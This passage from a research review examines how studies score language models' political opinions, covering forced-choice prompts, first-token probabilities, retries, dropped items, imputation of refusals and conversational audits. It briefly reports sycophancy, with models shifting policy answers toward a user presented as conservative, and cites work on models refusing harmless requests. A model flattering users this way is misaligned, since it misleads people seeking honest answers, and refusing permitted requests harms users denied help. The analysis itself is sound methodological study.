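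Tam suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of tests that rule out a balanced answer. This remains a hypothesis, because Tam compares open-ended replies from one small 2024 model with other researchers' tests of other models. It has some support from Barmettler (2026), who found in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that models' left lean on a policy questionnaire did not predict their votes on real Swiss referendums.

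The word "inherent" also suggests something that irrelevant changes would not affect. Kamal and colleagues tested this by training their four models further on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. The neutral text moved the scores about as often as the political text. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, and training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3's by 3.2. These were small, compressed models, and the extra training may have changed how they handle multiple-choice questions in general. But if learning to summarise papers can move a forced answer that far, the answer depends on more than political content.

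Models' answers also depend on who appears to be asking. In the study of six frontier models, answers to the same policy questions shifted greatly when the researchers presented the asker as a conservative Republican. They attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If they are right, some of the left lean under the default prompt could reflect the model's guess about who gives political tests to chatbots.

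The objection of Röttger and colleagues is also limited, because it applies only to items that a model would otherwise leave unanswered. Mistral 7B v0.1 answered 47 of the 62 statements without the forced-choice instruction and all 62 with it. If its answers to those 47 stayed the same when the instruction was added, a researcher could treat them as defaults and report the other 15 separately. If many of them changed, the instruction would be altering existing answers as well as adding the missing ones.

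## Reading an answer from probabilities when the text refuses

Researchers can also get a score from a model that would refuse to answer, without telling it to choose. In first-token scoring, which Debevc and colleagues use, they read the answer from the probabilities of the option labels instead of having the model write a reply.

### From first token to score

The researcher takes the probability *p* of each option's label as the first token of the reply, discards every other token and divides:

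rescaled share of option *k* = *p*(*k*) / sum of *p* over all the options

The sum in the denominator is the option mass, the total probability that the reply starts with one of the options. Dividing by it preserves the ratio between the options but hides how large the option mass was. Here are two invented models that receive the tax statement with only two options:

| First token of the reply | Model that usually declines | Model that usually answers |
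|---|---|---|
| "Agree" | 0.012 | 0.64 |
| "Disagree" | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| Opening of a refusal | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.082 | 0.03 |
| Option mass | 0.018 | 0.96 |
| Rescaled agreement | 67% | 67% |

For the first model, the calculation is 0.012 / 0.018 = 0.67. If that model wrote 100 replies at a temperature of 1, about 90 would open with a refusal and about two with an option. It still gets the same score as the second model, which would almost always answer.

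The 67 percent is the first model's probability of "Agree" given that its reply starts with one of the two options, and its replies almost never do. Rescaling also ignores some genuine answers, since a reply that opens with "Sure!" may name an option a few words later.

Even finding the right token takes some care, because many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front of it. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that looking up one version instead of the other could change a model's top answer on more than half of the questions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) therefore adds the versions' probabilities together. With numbers, a "2" may be the start of "20", so *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) counts a single digit only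 if the reply ends after it. Letters can be ambiguous in the same way, since "A" may be the first word of "A balanced view would be".

### Refusals in the first OpinionQA results

Santurkar and colleagues used first-token scoring in 2023 on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since superseded. As they left the "Refused" option out of each model's spread of opinion, they calculated a separate refusal probability:

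refusal probability = *p*("Refused") / sum of *p* over all listed options, including "Refused"

This formula detects a refusal only if the model picks the letter for "Refused". The probability that the model starts its reply with "As an AI" counts toward neither the opinion score nor the refusal score.

By this measure, OpenAI's three text-davinci models, which had further training on human examples or feedback, refused between 1.8 and 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the people in the polls. The base models scored higher, from 13 to 21 percent, but they were not necessarily reluctant to answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over five options would give "Refused" 20 percent.

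Santurkar and colleagues also checked the option mass, excluding "Refused". It varied between models and was notably high for those trained on human feedback. They considered the typical value, at least 30 percent on average, reasonable. But at 30 percent, most of the probability is on text that doesn't count toward the score. Much of that text may be harmless in a base model, such as a line break before the answer, but in a chat model it is more likely to be a polite opening or a refusal.

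### First tokens compared with written replies

To find out how much the ignored text matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared each model's most probable option with the answer it went on to write. They took 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA and gave them to six chat models of the time: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model saw every question ten times with the options in a different order. The researchers repeated this with four instructions:

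- **Low constraint:** select one of the listed options.
- **Medium:** select one and give only a single letter.
- **High:** select one and start the answer with a single letter.
- **Example:** select one, followed by a dummy question with the answer "C".

Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they kept "Refused" among the possible answers and counted a written refusal as choosing it. A mismatch therefore means that the first token and the text indicated different options, including cases where only one of them indicated a refusal.

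Llama 2 7B had the highest mismatch rate, 66.2 percent, and the highest refusal rate, 51.4 percent. Both rates fell as model size increased, to 13.3 percent and less than 10 percent respectively for the 70B version. Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch, but in many other cases the model wrote a scorable answer that differed from its most probable first token.

Stricter instructions generally reduced refusals, and reduced mismatches in every model except the second version of Mistral 7B. The example instead increased mismatches, producing more than the instruction to start with a letter did in five of the six models. Llama 2 70B gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the high constraint. The options changed places from run to run, so no opinion could have made C the favourite so often. The model was evidently copying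 the letter from the example. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example answer to "A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers shifted toward A and B.

In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when a model gives the same answer in all ten orders. For Llama 2 7B under the mildest instruction, entropy was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for text. A model that refuses in all ten orders also scores 0, so consistent refusals probably explain part of the written answers' stability.

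Unlike opinion questions, exam questions have correct answers that can show which reading is better. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 7B got 41.0 percent right when Wang and colleagues graded its text and 34.9 percent when they graded its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger gap for Gemma 7B, 50.8 against 30.2 percent. First tokens were the worse guide to what these models could answer. The choice hardly mattered for models with a low mismatch rate, such as Mistral 7B v0.2, which scored 53.6 percent on text and 53.2 percent on first tokens.

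The comparison depends on reading the text correctly. String matching on the option letter correctly identified the answer given in only 55 percent of replies, and in 25 percent of those from Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a version of Mistral 7B on 1,000 of them to identify the answer. It was right on 99 percent of replies held back from training. Training on just 80 replies gave 96 percent accuracy, compared with 35 percent for the same model with no training or examples. The test replies came from the same five models as the training replies, so the classifier may do worse on replies from other models.

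Santurkar and colleagues' study found low refusal rates, which seems to contradict these results, but it tested older models, so neither study disproves the other. Its first-token scoring would also have missed any refusal that those models wrote out in words.

### The case for probabilities

First-token scoring still has advantages. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every option, without the randomness of sampling replies. A small number of written replies can easily miss a minority answer. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10 percent has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The chance is that high because, with two options, that temperature lowers the option's probability to about 4 percent.

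For base models, which only continue text, probabilities are often the only practical measure. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), the researchers asked chat models for a single number from 1 to 6. For base models, they removed that instruction, inserted four example ratings from an unrelated survey and ended the prompt with "Rating (1-6):". The example ratings all differ (6, 1, 4 and 2), which should limit the kind of copying that Wang and colleagues found. The score is then the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their rescaled probabilities.

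The best evidence against the method since 2024 comes from *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025). The study gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's vote or opinions. It compared eight ways of obtaining an answer across 32 million simulated responses. First-token scoring did poorly, especially with smaller models, and the paper advises against methods based on token probabilities.

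One weakness was instability. The researchers presented the options with or without letters and in normal or reversed order, and measured agreement between the four versions with kappa, where 1 is again perfect agreement. For the largest models they found:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after the words "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Software permits only a listed option | 0.74 |
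| Free text, which the model then sorts into an option | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues recommend methods that restrict what the model can write, such as the third one in the table. This advice needs some care for value questionnaires, because their models were predicting other people's answers and they leave open whether the findings apply to tests of a model's own views. Restricting the output also hides refusals, as rescaling does. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest, so a model that would have declined in 90 percent of its replies picks an option every time.

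### Scoring the whole answer

A researcher can score the complete text of an option, such as "A. Strongly agree", instead of only its first token. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the probability of an option as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The options' probabilities add up to at most one, and the remainder is the probability of any other text.

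Multiplication puts long options at a disadvantage, because every extra token can only lower the product. Shen and colleagues correct for this with perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an option with *m* tokens:

1 / perplexity = (product of the token probabilities)^(1/*m*)

They divide this value by its sum over all the options. Using 206 questions from the World Values Survey, they compared this sequence scoring with first tokens and with ten sampled replies per question. They varied the prompt style, the order of the options and the labels. Sequence scoring was the most stable of the three methods overall, although larger models were more stable under every method.

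Some of this stability may come from the formula. Suppose "Agree" and "Disagree" each take four tokens with their labels, their first tokens have the probabilities 0.012 and 0.006 from the earlier example, and the other three tokens are certain once the first is there. The fourth roots are 0.331 and 0.278, so the share for "Agree" falls from 67 to 54 percent. Scores closer to even will also differ less from one prompt to the next. This is consistent with the results when the prompt style changed. Sequence scoring produced smaller shifts in the distribution for every model, but it kept the top answer more stable only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

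Shen and colleagues also note that a method giving every option the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. They therefore tested whether the scores were related to anything else the models did. For a question about the importance of family, for example, the model rated two responses to a proposal that elderly parents move in. Correlations between values and ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and were absent or negative for some weaker models. With written answers, the correlation reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, but no method was consistently better than the others. Sequence scoring also ignores refusals once the researcher has rescaled the scores.

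### Keeping the refusal in view

The simplest remedy is to publish the option mass beside the rescaled score. Several studies from late 2026 record it, under different names. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* has a "digit mass", and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* uses an "option mass" to check whether the model followed the format. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* sets a threshold of 0.90 for the total probability of the valid answers among the five most likely tokens. The researchers consider results below it unreliable and exclude them from any analysis that needs the full distribution. The declining model in the example, with an option mass of 0.018, would fail this test.

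A high option mass is reassuring only if the model was free to begin its reply differently. One of Shen and colleagues' prompts starts the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option". Almost any model will then continue with a letter, even one that would never have written those words itself. In that case, the option mass shows how the model continues after the prompt has agreed to choose on its behalf.

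Researchers can also measure refusal from probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal openings such as "I am an AI language model". The method needs adapting for a questionnaire because the list includes "No,", which is an ordinary answer to many opinion questions. The list also contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", so some refusals count twice.

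### What current models allow

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read all of its probabilities. Toolkits such as *QSTN* (2025) offer token probabilities, restricted answers and free text, so a researcher can compare all three on the same items.

This method is largely unavailable for the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI also lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting it. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional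 for all Gemini 3 models.

Turning reasoning off to get probabilities also changes what the researcher is testing, because some models reason by default. GPT-6 Luna, for example, does so at medium effort. With open-weight reasoning models, Ahnert and colleagues took the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. Those probabilities depend on the reasoning the model wrote in that run, so they may differ in another run, and the method is no longer free of sampling noise.

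When a provider returns only the most likely tokens and the model refuses, those tokens may not include any of the answer options. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20 tokens and keeps the option letters. If it finds no usable letter, it gives every option the same probability. On an item with two options, a model that was certain to refuse would then score 50 percent agreement, the same as a model that was evenly divided between them.

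## Asking again, dropping items and filling in missing answers

When a model refuses to answer an item, researchers usually ask again, drop the item or fill in a value before calculating the score. Each method assumes something about why the answer is missing, so a method that is harmless on one questionnaire can mislead on another.

### Why an answer is missing

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three cases, which Stef van Buuren's textbook introduces in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Every data point has some chance of being missing, and the cases differ in what that chance depends on:

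| Statistical term | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example with a language model | Average of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to the data | The connection to the provider fails | Unbiased, though less precise |
| Missing at random | Features the researcher has recorded | The model refuses more items on abortion than on taxes | Biased, but the researcher can correct it |
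| Missing not at random | The missing answer itself | The model withholds its most extreme answers | Biased by an unknown amount |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps have to be random only among items that share the same recorded features, such as topic. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items on taxes and 20 on abortion, each scored from 0 to 100. A model answers all the tax items, averaging 40, and half of the abortion items, averaging 10. The average of its 30 answers is 30. If the refused abortion items would also have averaged 10, the researcher can get the correct figure, 25, by averaging each topic separately and then averaging the two results. But if the model would have scored 0 on every item it refused, the correct figure is 22.5, and the researcher can't tell from the recorded answers which is the case.

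According to *MCAR, MAR, MNAR*, analysts commonly assume that the recorded features explain which answers are missing. If an answer's absence may depend on what the answer would have been, any correction needs strong assumptions, so analysts typically vary those assumptions and report the range of results.

Language models' missing answers do not all follow the same pattern. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave models a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning. Whether LLaMa skipped an item seemed unrelated to the item's content, which is consistent with data missing completely at random. One part of *Framing the Narrative* put a short description of the user before each political survey question. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the prompts about abortion on the first attempt, but 2.5 percent of those about the war in Ukraine. It also refused more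 often when the user was described as conservative (25.5 percent) than as liberal (16.2 percent) or ideologically neutral (11.9 percent). These missing answers clearly depend on the topic and the user description, which are both recorded. They may also depend on what the model would have answered, but the refusals alone are not enough to determine this.

All three cases assume that an answer exists even though it wasn't recorded. With people this is often true. Before Slovenia's independence plebiscite in December 1990, some survey respondents said "don't know", but each of them would end up as a yes or a no, because the rules counted anyone who stayed at home as a no. Estimates that treated the don't-knows as missing at random came very close to the result.

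In other surveys, people give no answer because the question does not apply to them. Kroh (2006) regards this as a valid response in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*. Imputation then replaces it with what Kroh calls "counterfactual estimates", or guesses at what the person would say if the question did apply.

When a chat model replies "I don't have personal opinions", an answer may or may not be missing. If one is, it could be the option the model picks under a forced-choice instruction, the one it gives in the occasional run when it does answer, or the side its essays tend to favour. Röttger and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice and written answers showed that these can differ, so a researcher who fills in the answer needs to say which of them it is meant to estimate. No answer is missing if the aim is to record the model's default behaviour, because the refusal is that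 behaviour.

### Asking again

Researchers can put the same item to a model as often as their budget allows, which is rarely possible with people. A retry sends the prompt again in the hope that the model will answer this time. This needs some randomness in the sampling, since at a temperature of zero the model will usually repeat its refusal. If *a* is the chance that a single reply contains an answer, and the attempts are independent, then:

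chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If a model has a 10 percent chance of answering an item on each attempt, a first attempt and ten retries will produce at least one answer 69 percent of the time. Retrying would therefore raise coverage on such items from 10 to 69 percent, even though the model still refuses nine times out of ten.

The software stops at the first answer it can score, so it samples only from replies in which the model answers. When it records an answer, the chance of a particular option is that option's share of those replies, which is also what rescaled first-token probabilities estimate. The invented model from the previous section begins 1.8 percent of its replies with an option. If those are its only answers, eleven attempts have an 18 percent chance of producing one, and that answer will be "Agree" two times in three. The completed answer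 sheet then looks the same as one from a model that agreed on the first attempt.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. The prompts ended with a request to choose one of the listed answers, and GPT-3.5 matched each reply to an option or marked it invalid. GPT-3.5's labels agreed with Rozado's own on 93 percent of a sample of 119 replies. After an invalid reply, the software tried again up to ten times. If it still had no valid answer, it left the item blank, or picked an option at random on the three tests that do not accept blanks. It needed a random answer for only 105 of 96,240 items.

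On average, 11 percent of a model's replies were invalid. The rate was below 1 percent for some models but 33 percent for GPT-4 and 31 percent for Claude Instant, mostly because these two often replied that they had no political preferences. The rate counts every reply, so an item that took five attempts adds four invalid replies and one valid one. It therefore does not show how many items GPT-4 declined at first. The random answers were too few to matter much. Retries probably had more influence on the scores, in which an answer given after several refusals counts as much as an immediate one.

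Rozado also repeated the experiment without the closing request, with a lower temperature and longer replies. The average invalid rate rose to 20 percent, but the chat models' scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the closing request did not cause the general lean to the left in models of that time. It is weaker evidence about the items those models tended to refuse, because the scores were still based only on replies that contained an answer.

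*Framing the Narrative* allowed up to six attempts at each prompt with a user description. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of these prompts on the first attempt, and about 12 percent still had no usable rating after the last. If every attempt had an independent 17.9 percent chance of refusal, only about 3 prompts in 100,000 would have been refused all six times. The model evidently refuses some prompts almost every time and others only occasionally, and retries mostly recover ratings for the second group.

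The gap between the model's average answers to liberal and conservative users was also smaller in the answers recovered by retrying. On a five-point scale, it was 0.472 points over those answers and 0.615 points over all the usable answers. This may be because the recovered answers concern different topics, but it is still a reason not to assume that the prompts with no rating after six attempts resemble the ones the model answered.

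Asking again does little to reduce some non-answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of the prompts with user descriptions, even after all the attempts. In most of the failures, it gave an overview of the issue without a rating, and raising the length limit from 15 to 150 tokens in a test did not help. In a more extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused to answer the vet dilemma, even when Huang rewrote the question to swap "yes" and "no".

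Retrying is a sensible remedy for lost connections and badly formatted digits, where the model was going to answer anyway. When the model refuses, the number of attempts is part of the result. *Framing the Narrative* reports refusal rates from the first attempt, so retries don't hide them. Costa and colleagues changed the instruction when they asked again, and answers obtained that way should also be labelled, because they come from a different prompt.

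### Dropping questions and replies

The simplest response to a gap is to leave it out of the average. If *r* is the share of missing items:

error from dropping = *r* × (average of the answered items − average the missing items would have had)

The error is small when few answers are missing or when the missing answers would have been similar to the answers given. To keep models comparable when they refuse different questions, researchers often remove a question for every model if any one of them failed to answer it.

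In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey to compare ten commercial models with 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel. They selected 47 questions on values and opinions, including 21 from a short form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Three of the climate questions have three versions each, so the models received 53 items. The researchers gave each model every item 20 times with no system prompt and used its most common valid answer to each item.

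They then removed every item that at least one model had refused all 20 times, which left 45 of the 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never answered seven of the eight removed items. The DeepSeek and Mistral models had answered all 53, but their answers to those eight were dropped because other companies' models had refused them.

Most of the removed questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions. They included the two that people skipped most, which asked them to place themselves on a left-right scale (14.9 percent gave no answer) and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2 percent). Every other question had a non-response rate below 10 percent. People and models may have had different reasons for not answering, since a person may not think in terms of left and right, while a model may say that it has no politics. Whatever the reason, removing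 these questions excludes some of those on which disagreement is most interesting.

The models' scores changed too. Wightman and colleagues measure alignment from 0 to 1, based on how close the model's answer is to each person's. Nine of the ten scores fell when they removed the eight items:

| Model | Refusals, all items | Refusals, remaining items | Alignment, all items | Alignment, remaining items |
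|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 11.4% | 0.614 | 0.584 |

The averages for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium fell, so these models must have agreed with people more on the removed questions than on the remaining ones. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had answered almost none of the removed questions, hardly changed. Removing the items puts all the models on the same questionnaire, but it makes the models that had answered everything look worse.

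The rule is also lenient, because it keeps any question the model answers at least once in 20 attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering on each attempt would pass this test 88 percent of the time, and its "most common answer" might then come from only one or two replies.

To check how much the choice of items mattered, the researchers resampled each model's 20 replies, including refusals, and reapplied the rule 5,000 times. Between 41 and 45 items remained each time. The models' overall scores shifted, but the differences between groups of people, such as the higher alignment with Swedes than with Bulgarians, were stable. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the group differences are reliable but a model's exact score has little meaning. That conclusion is fair for the questions they kept, but the eight excluded items never returned in this check, so it cannot show whether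 including them would have changed the group differences.

Researchers can also create gaps by discarding answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two replies made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of each model's answers to questions about its stated preferences. The paper accepts "Depends" as a valid position on a complicated moral question but excludes both replies, because ties would prevent it from ranking the values. The remaining answers cover at most about half of a model's comparisons, and a model at 100 percent has no answers left to rank. Readers who saw only the rankings would not know how often the models had declined to put one value first.

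Dropping replies in pairs ensures that the two averages being compared cover the same questions. To compare replies to liberal and conservative users, *Framing the Narrative* kept a reply only if the model had also answered the same question from an otherwise identical user of the opposite ideology. This retained 78.9 percent of the pairs for Claude Haiku 5.5 and reduced its gap between the two groups from 0.615 to 0.579. The result still applies only to questions the model answers for both kinds of user.

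Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating to 47 percent of the prompts from conservatives and 37 percent of those from liberals. Pairing reduced its gap from 1.06 to 0.90, but the researchers decided they could not correct for the difference in missing answers and left Gemini out of this part of the study.

### Filling in a value

Imputation keeps every item in the score. If *r* is again the share of missing answers:

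new average = (1 − *r*) × average of the answered items + *r* × fill value

Suppose a model's answers average 20 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and it refuses 40 percent of the items. Midpoint imputation, which scores each refusal as 50, gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32. The model looks more moderate, although none of its answers has changed. It also has the same score as a model that answered every item and averaged 32. A model that averages 80 and refuses as often would move to 68, so the gap between it and the first model would shrink from 60 points to 36.

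The result is correct only if the missing answers would have averaged 50. That is doubtful if a model mainly refuses contested items, because its answers to those could be more extreme than its answers to the rest. Some questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test, also have no midpoint option.

The best argument for midpoint imputation is that a user who reads arguments for both sides comes away with the middle position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests midpoint imputation as an alternative rule for this reason, but finds that it can shrink real effects and create false ones. The argument fits a balanced essay much better than a reply such as "I can't discuss that", which gives the user no position.

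In *Framing the Narrative*, scoring Claude Haiku 5.5's non-answers as neutral reduced the gap between its replies to liberals and conservatives from 0.615 to 0.551. The drop was small, about 10 percent, because most of the ratings were present. The formula implies roughly the same drop when 12 percent of ratings are missing.

Filling in refusals with the midpoint of the scale can also favour a model when scores are based on the distance between two sets of answers, because the midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer. Under Wightman and colleagues' formula, a midpoint answer on a five-point scale scores at least 0.6 with every respondent, while an answer at one end can score as little as 0.2. Their two best-aligned models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer at the midpoint, though these were the models' own answers, not imputed ones.

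*GYROval* (2026) excludes refusals from its main analysis but also tests replacing them with the item's most common answer. Rozado used random answers as a last resort. These landed near the political centre on average, so they pull a score toward the middle much as midpoint imputation does, but with added noise.

Filling each gap with a single value also makes the score look too certain. If a model refuses an item in all ten runs and the researcher enters 50 each time, the item appears perfectly stable. Multiple imputation, a standard method in survey research, avoids this. It fills each gap several times with different plausible values estimated from the recorded data, and includes the variation between them in the uncertainty of the final result. It still assumes that the missing answers exist and that the recorded data can predict them.

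### Refusals in a study of Swiss politics

Barmettler combined several of these methods in a June 2026 study, whose results show how they interact. The first part uses Smartvote, a Swiss website that compares voters' views with those of candidates. Barmettler gave 72 models the questionnaire from the 2023 parliamentary election and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The analysis covers 67 policy questions and excludes eight about dividing up a budget. The possible answers are yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). Barmettler used a system prompt to instruct the models to reply with only one of these answers, and any reply that the software could not read counted as 50.

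Barmettler excluded four models that left more than 25 percent of the questions unanswered: Gemini 3.1 Pro (83.6 percent), QVQ-72B (53.7), o1-preview (32.8) and Gemini 3 Flash (25.4). Barmettler also excluded one model with only eight recorded answers and one duplicate, which left 66 models. Gemini 3 Flash left 17 of the 67 questions unanswered. If it had answered one more, it would have stayed in the study, with a 50 filled in for nearly a quarter of its answers. Pate and colleagues set the limit at 10 percent in their study. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, and it makes the remaining sample more willing to answer than language models in general.

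The limit matters because of how the study measures agreement:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference between the answers / 100²)

An imputed 50 gets an agreement score of 75 against a yes or a no, and about 94 against a "rather yes" or a "rather no". A model that refused every question would therefore score at least 75 percent agreement with every politician. Two models that refused the same question would be scored as agreeing on it perfectly. Barmettler reports that 19 leading models agree with each other 92.3 percent on average, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians of the same party. Shared refusals could have raised the models' average, although the 25 percent limit restricts how much.

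Barmettler also placed the 66 models on a political map calculated from the politicians' answers alone. The models formed a tight cluster to the left of the average member of parliament. To test whether filling in missing answers with the midpoint, 50, had caused this, Barmettler repeated the calculation with 0, 25, 75 and 100. The cluster was clearly separate from the parliamentary average every time, so the choice of 50 did not cause the separation.

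The check is limited because filling every gap with 100 moves a model left on some questions and right on others, and much of the movement may cancel out. For example, a yes to a national minimum wage, one of the Smartvote questions, is a left-wing answer, while a yes to lower taxes would be a right-wing one. A harder test would fill each gap with whichever answer moved the model furthest to the right.

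In the second part of the study, nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. The prompts contained the government's official information in German, French, Italian or Romansh, as a brief summary, a more detailed version, or a full version with the arguments on both sides. The only permitted answers were yes and no. Here Barmettler left refusals out instead of giving them a middle value.

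How often the models refused depended on both the language and the amount of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the brief German prompts used in the main analysis, so Barmettler excluded it. It refused only 13 percent when given the full text, and 54 percent in Romansh. Grok 4.20 refused more often with longer text. With the two longer versions, it refused 22 to 27 percent of the German prompts and 50 to 73 percent of the French ones, but less than 9 percent under all other conditions. If the main analysis had used the full text, Gemini would have stayed under the 25 percent limit from the first part, while Grok would have come close to the limit or exceeded it. Which models were excluded therefore depended on the kind of prompt used in the main analysis.

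Mistral Large provides the clearest example of how much the treatment of refusals can matter. With the brief prompts it voted yes on 17 percent of the referendums in German and 82 percent in Romansh. But it had refused 42 percent of the Romansh prompts, so the second figure is based on about 28 answers, roughly 23 of them yes. Barmettler notes that the rate would fall to about 48 percent if the refusals counted as no. The other two imputed figures below come from the same formula:

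| Treatment of the Romansh refusals | Mistral's yes rate in Romansh |
|---|---|
| Left out | 82% |
| Counted as half yes, half no | 69% |
| Filled in at Mistral's German yes rate | 55% |
| Counted as no | 48% |

Mistral votes yes much more often in Romansh than in German under all four rules, so refusals do not fully account for the difference. But the gap ranges from 31 to 65 percentage points depending on the rule. The answers Mistral gave cannot show which figure is right, because the missing votes may be the ones that would have been no.

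Leaving out refusals can also make a model look more consistent. Barmettler counts a vote as consistent if all of a model's readable answers to it agree across the four languages. When Mistral refuses a prompt in Romansh, only its answers in the other three languages have to match. Mistral was consistent on 50 percent of the votes, the lowest figure in the study, and answers to the refused prompts could not have raised it.

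## Treating refusal as a result and putting bounds on the score

Researchers can report how often the model answers separately from what it answers, instead of converting each refusal into a number. If they still want an overall score, they can publish the range of scores that the missing answers allow instead of filling in one value.

### What one average hides

Take a question about whether abortion should be legal, scored from 0 (never) to 10 (always), with each refusal entered as 5. Three invented systems each talk to equal numbers of liberal and conservative users:

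| System | Share answered | Average answer to liberals | Average answer to conservatives | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | None | None | 5 |
| Always gives a balanced view | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with each user | 100% | 9 | 1 | 5 |

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, published in September 2026, the political scientist Joan Timoneda argues that the average describes the system that always gives a balanced view, but not the system that agrees with everybody, which never gives an answer near 5.

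An average can also hide a trade-off. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matched requests from opposite political sides, such as to argue that socialism is good and to argue that capitalism is good. They scored each pair of replies for equal treatment in tone and framing, and each reply for helpfulness. A model that hedges about everything does well on equal treatment and badly on helpfulness. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, equal treatment rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.6 percent.

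### An audit by conversation

Timoneda's study audits systems through conversation instead of a questionnaire. The user chats with the system before asking one main question per topic, with no list of options and no value profile. The design follows experiments in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names. Timoneda used scripted users in place of applicants and randomly assigned each one a political identity.

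In the abortion conversations, the user says hello, mentions an upcoming election, gives a view over several messages and thanks the system. The view comes in five versions, from strongly conservative through undecided to strongly liberal. The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they want. In a no-persona condition, the conversation opens with the question.

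The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, 7,500 in total. The six systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda reached the first three through their developers' APIs, so the results don't reflect system prompts such as the one Anthropic adds in its Claude apps.

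GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also served as judges. A reply that called the issue a toss-up in its own voice counted as a position and could score 5. A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The judges agreed on the label in 93.9 percent of cases, and Timoneda excluded the rest. The main findings were the same with either judge alone.

Some replies that count as refusals may still lean one way. Timoneda had scored 700 pilot replies by hand, and the judges later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 208 of those 555 a 6 or a 7, slightly on the side of legal abortion.

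### Who gets an answer about abortion

The no-persona condition comes closest to an ordinary questionnaire, and in it five of the six systems look alike. GPT-5.5 refused the opening question about abortion 2 percent of the time, while the other five refused it 98 to 100 percent of the time. Differences among those five appeared once users had revealed their politics and pressed for an answer:

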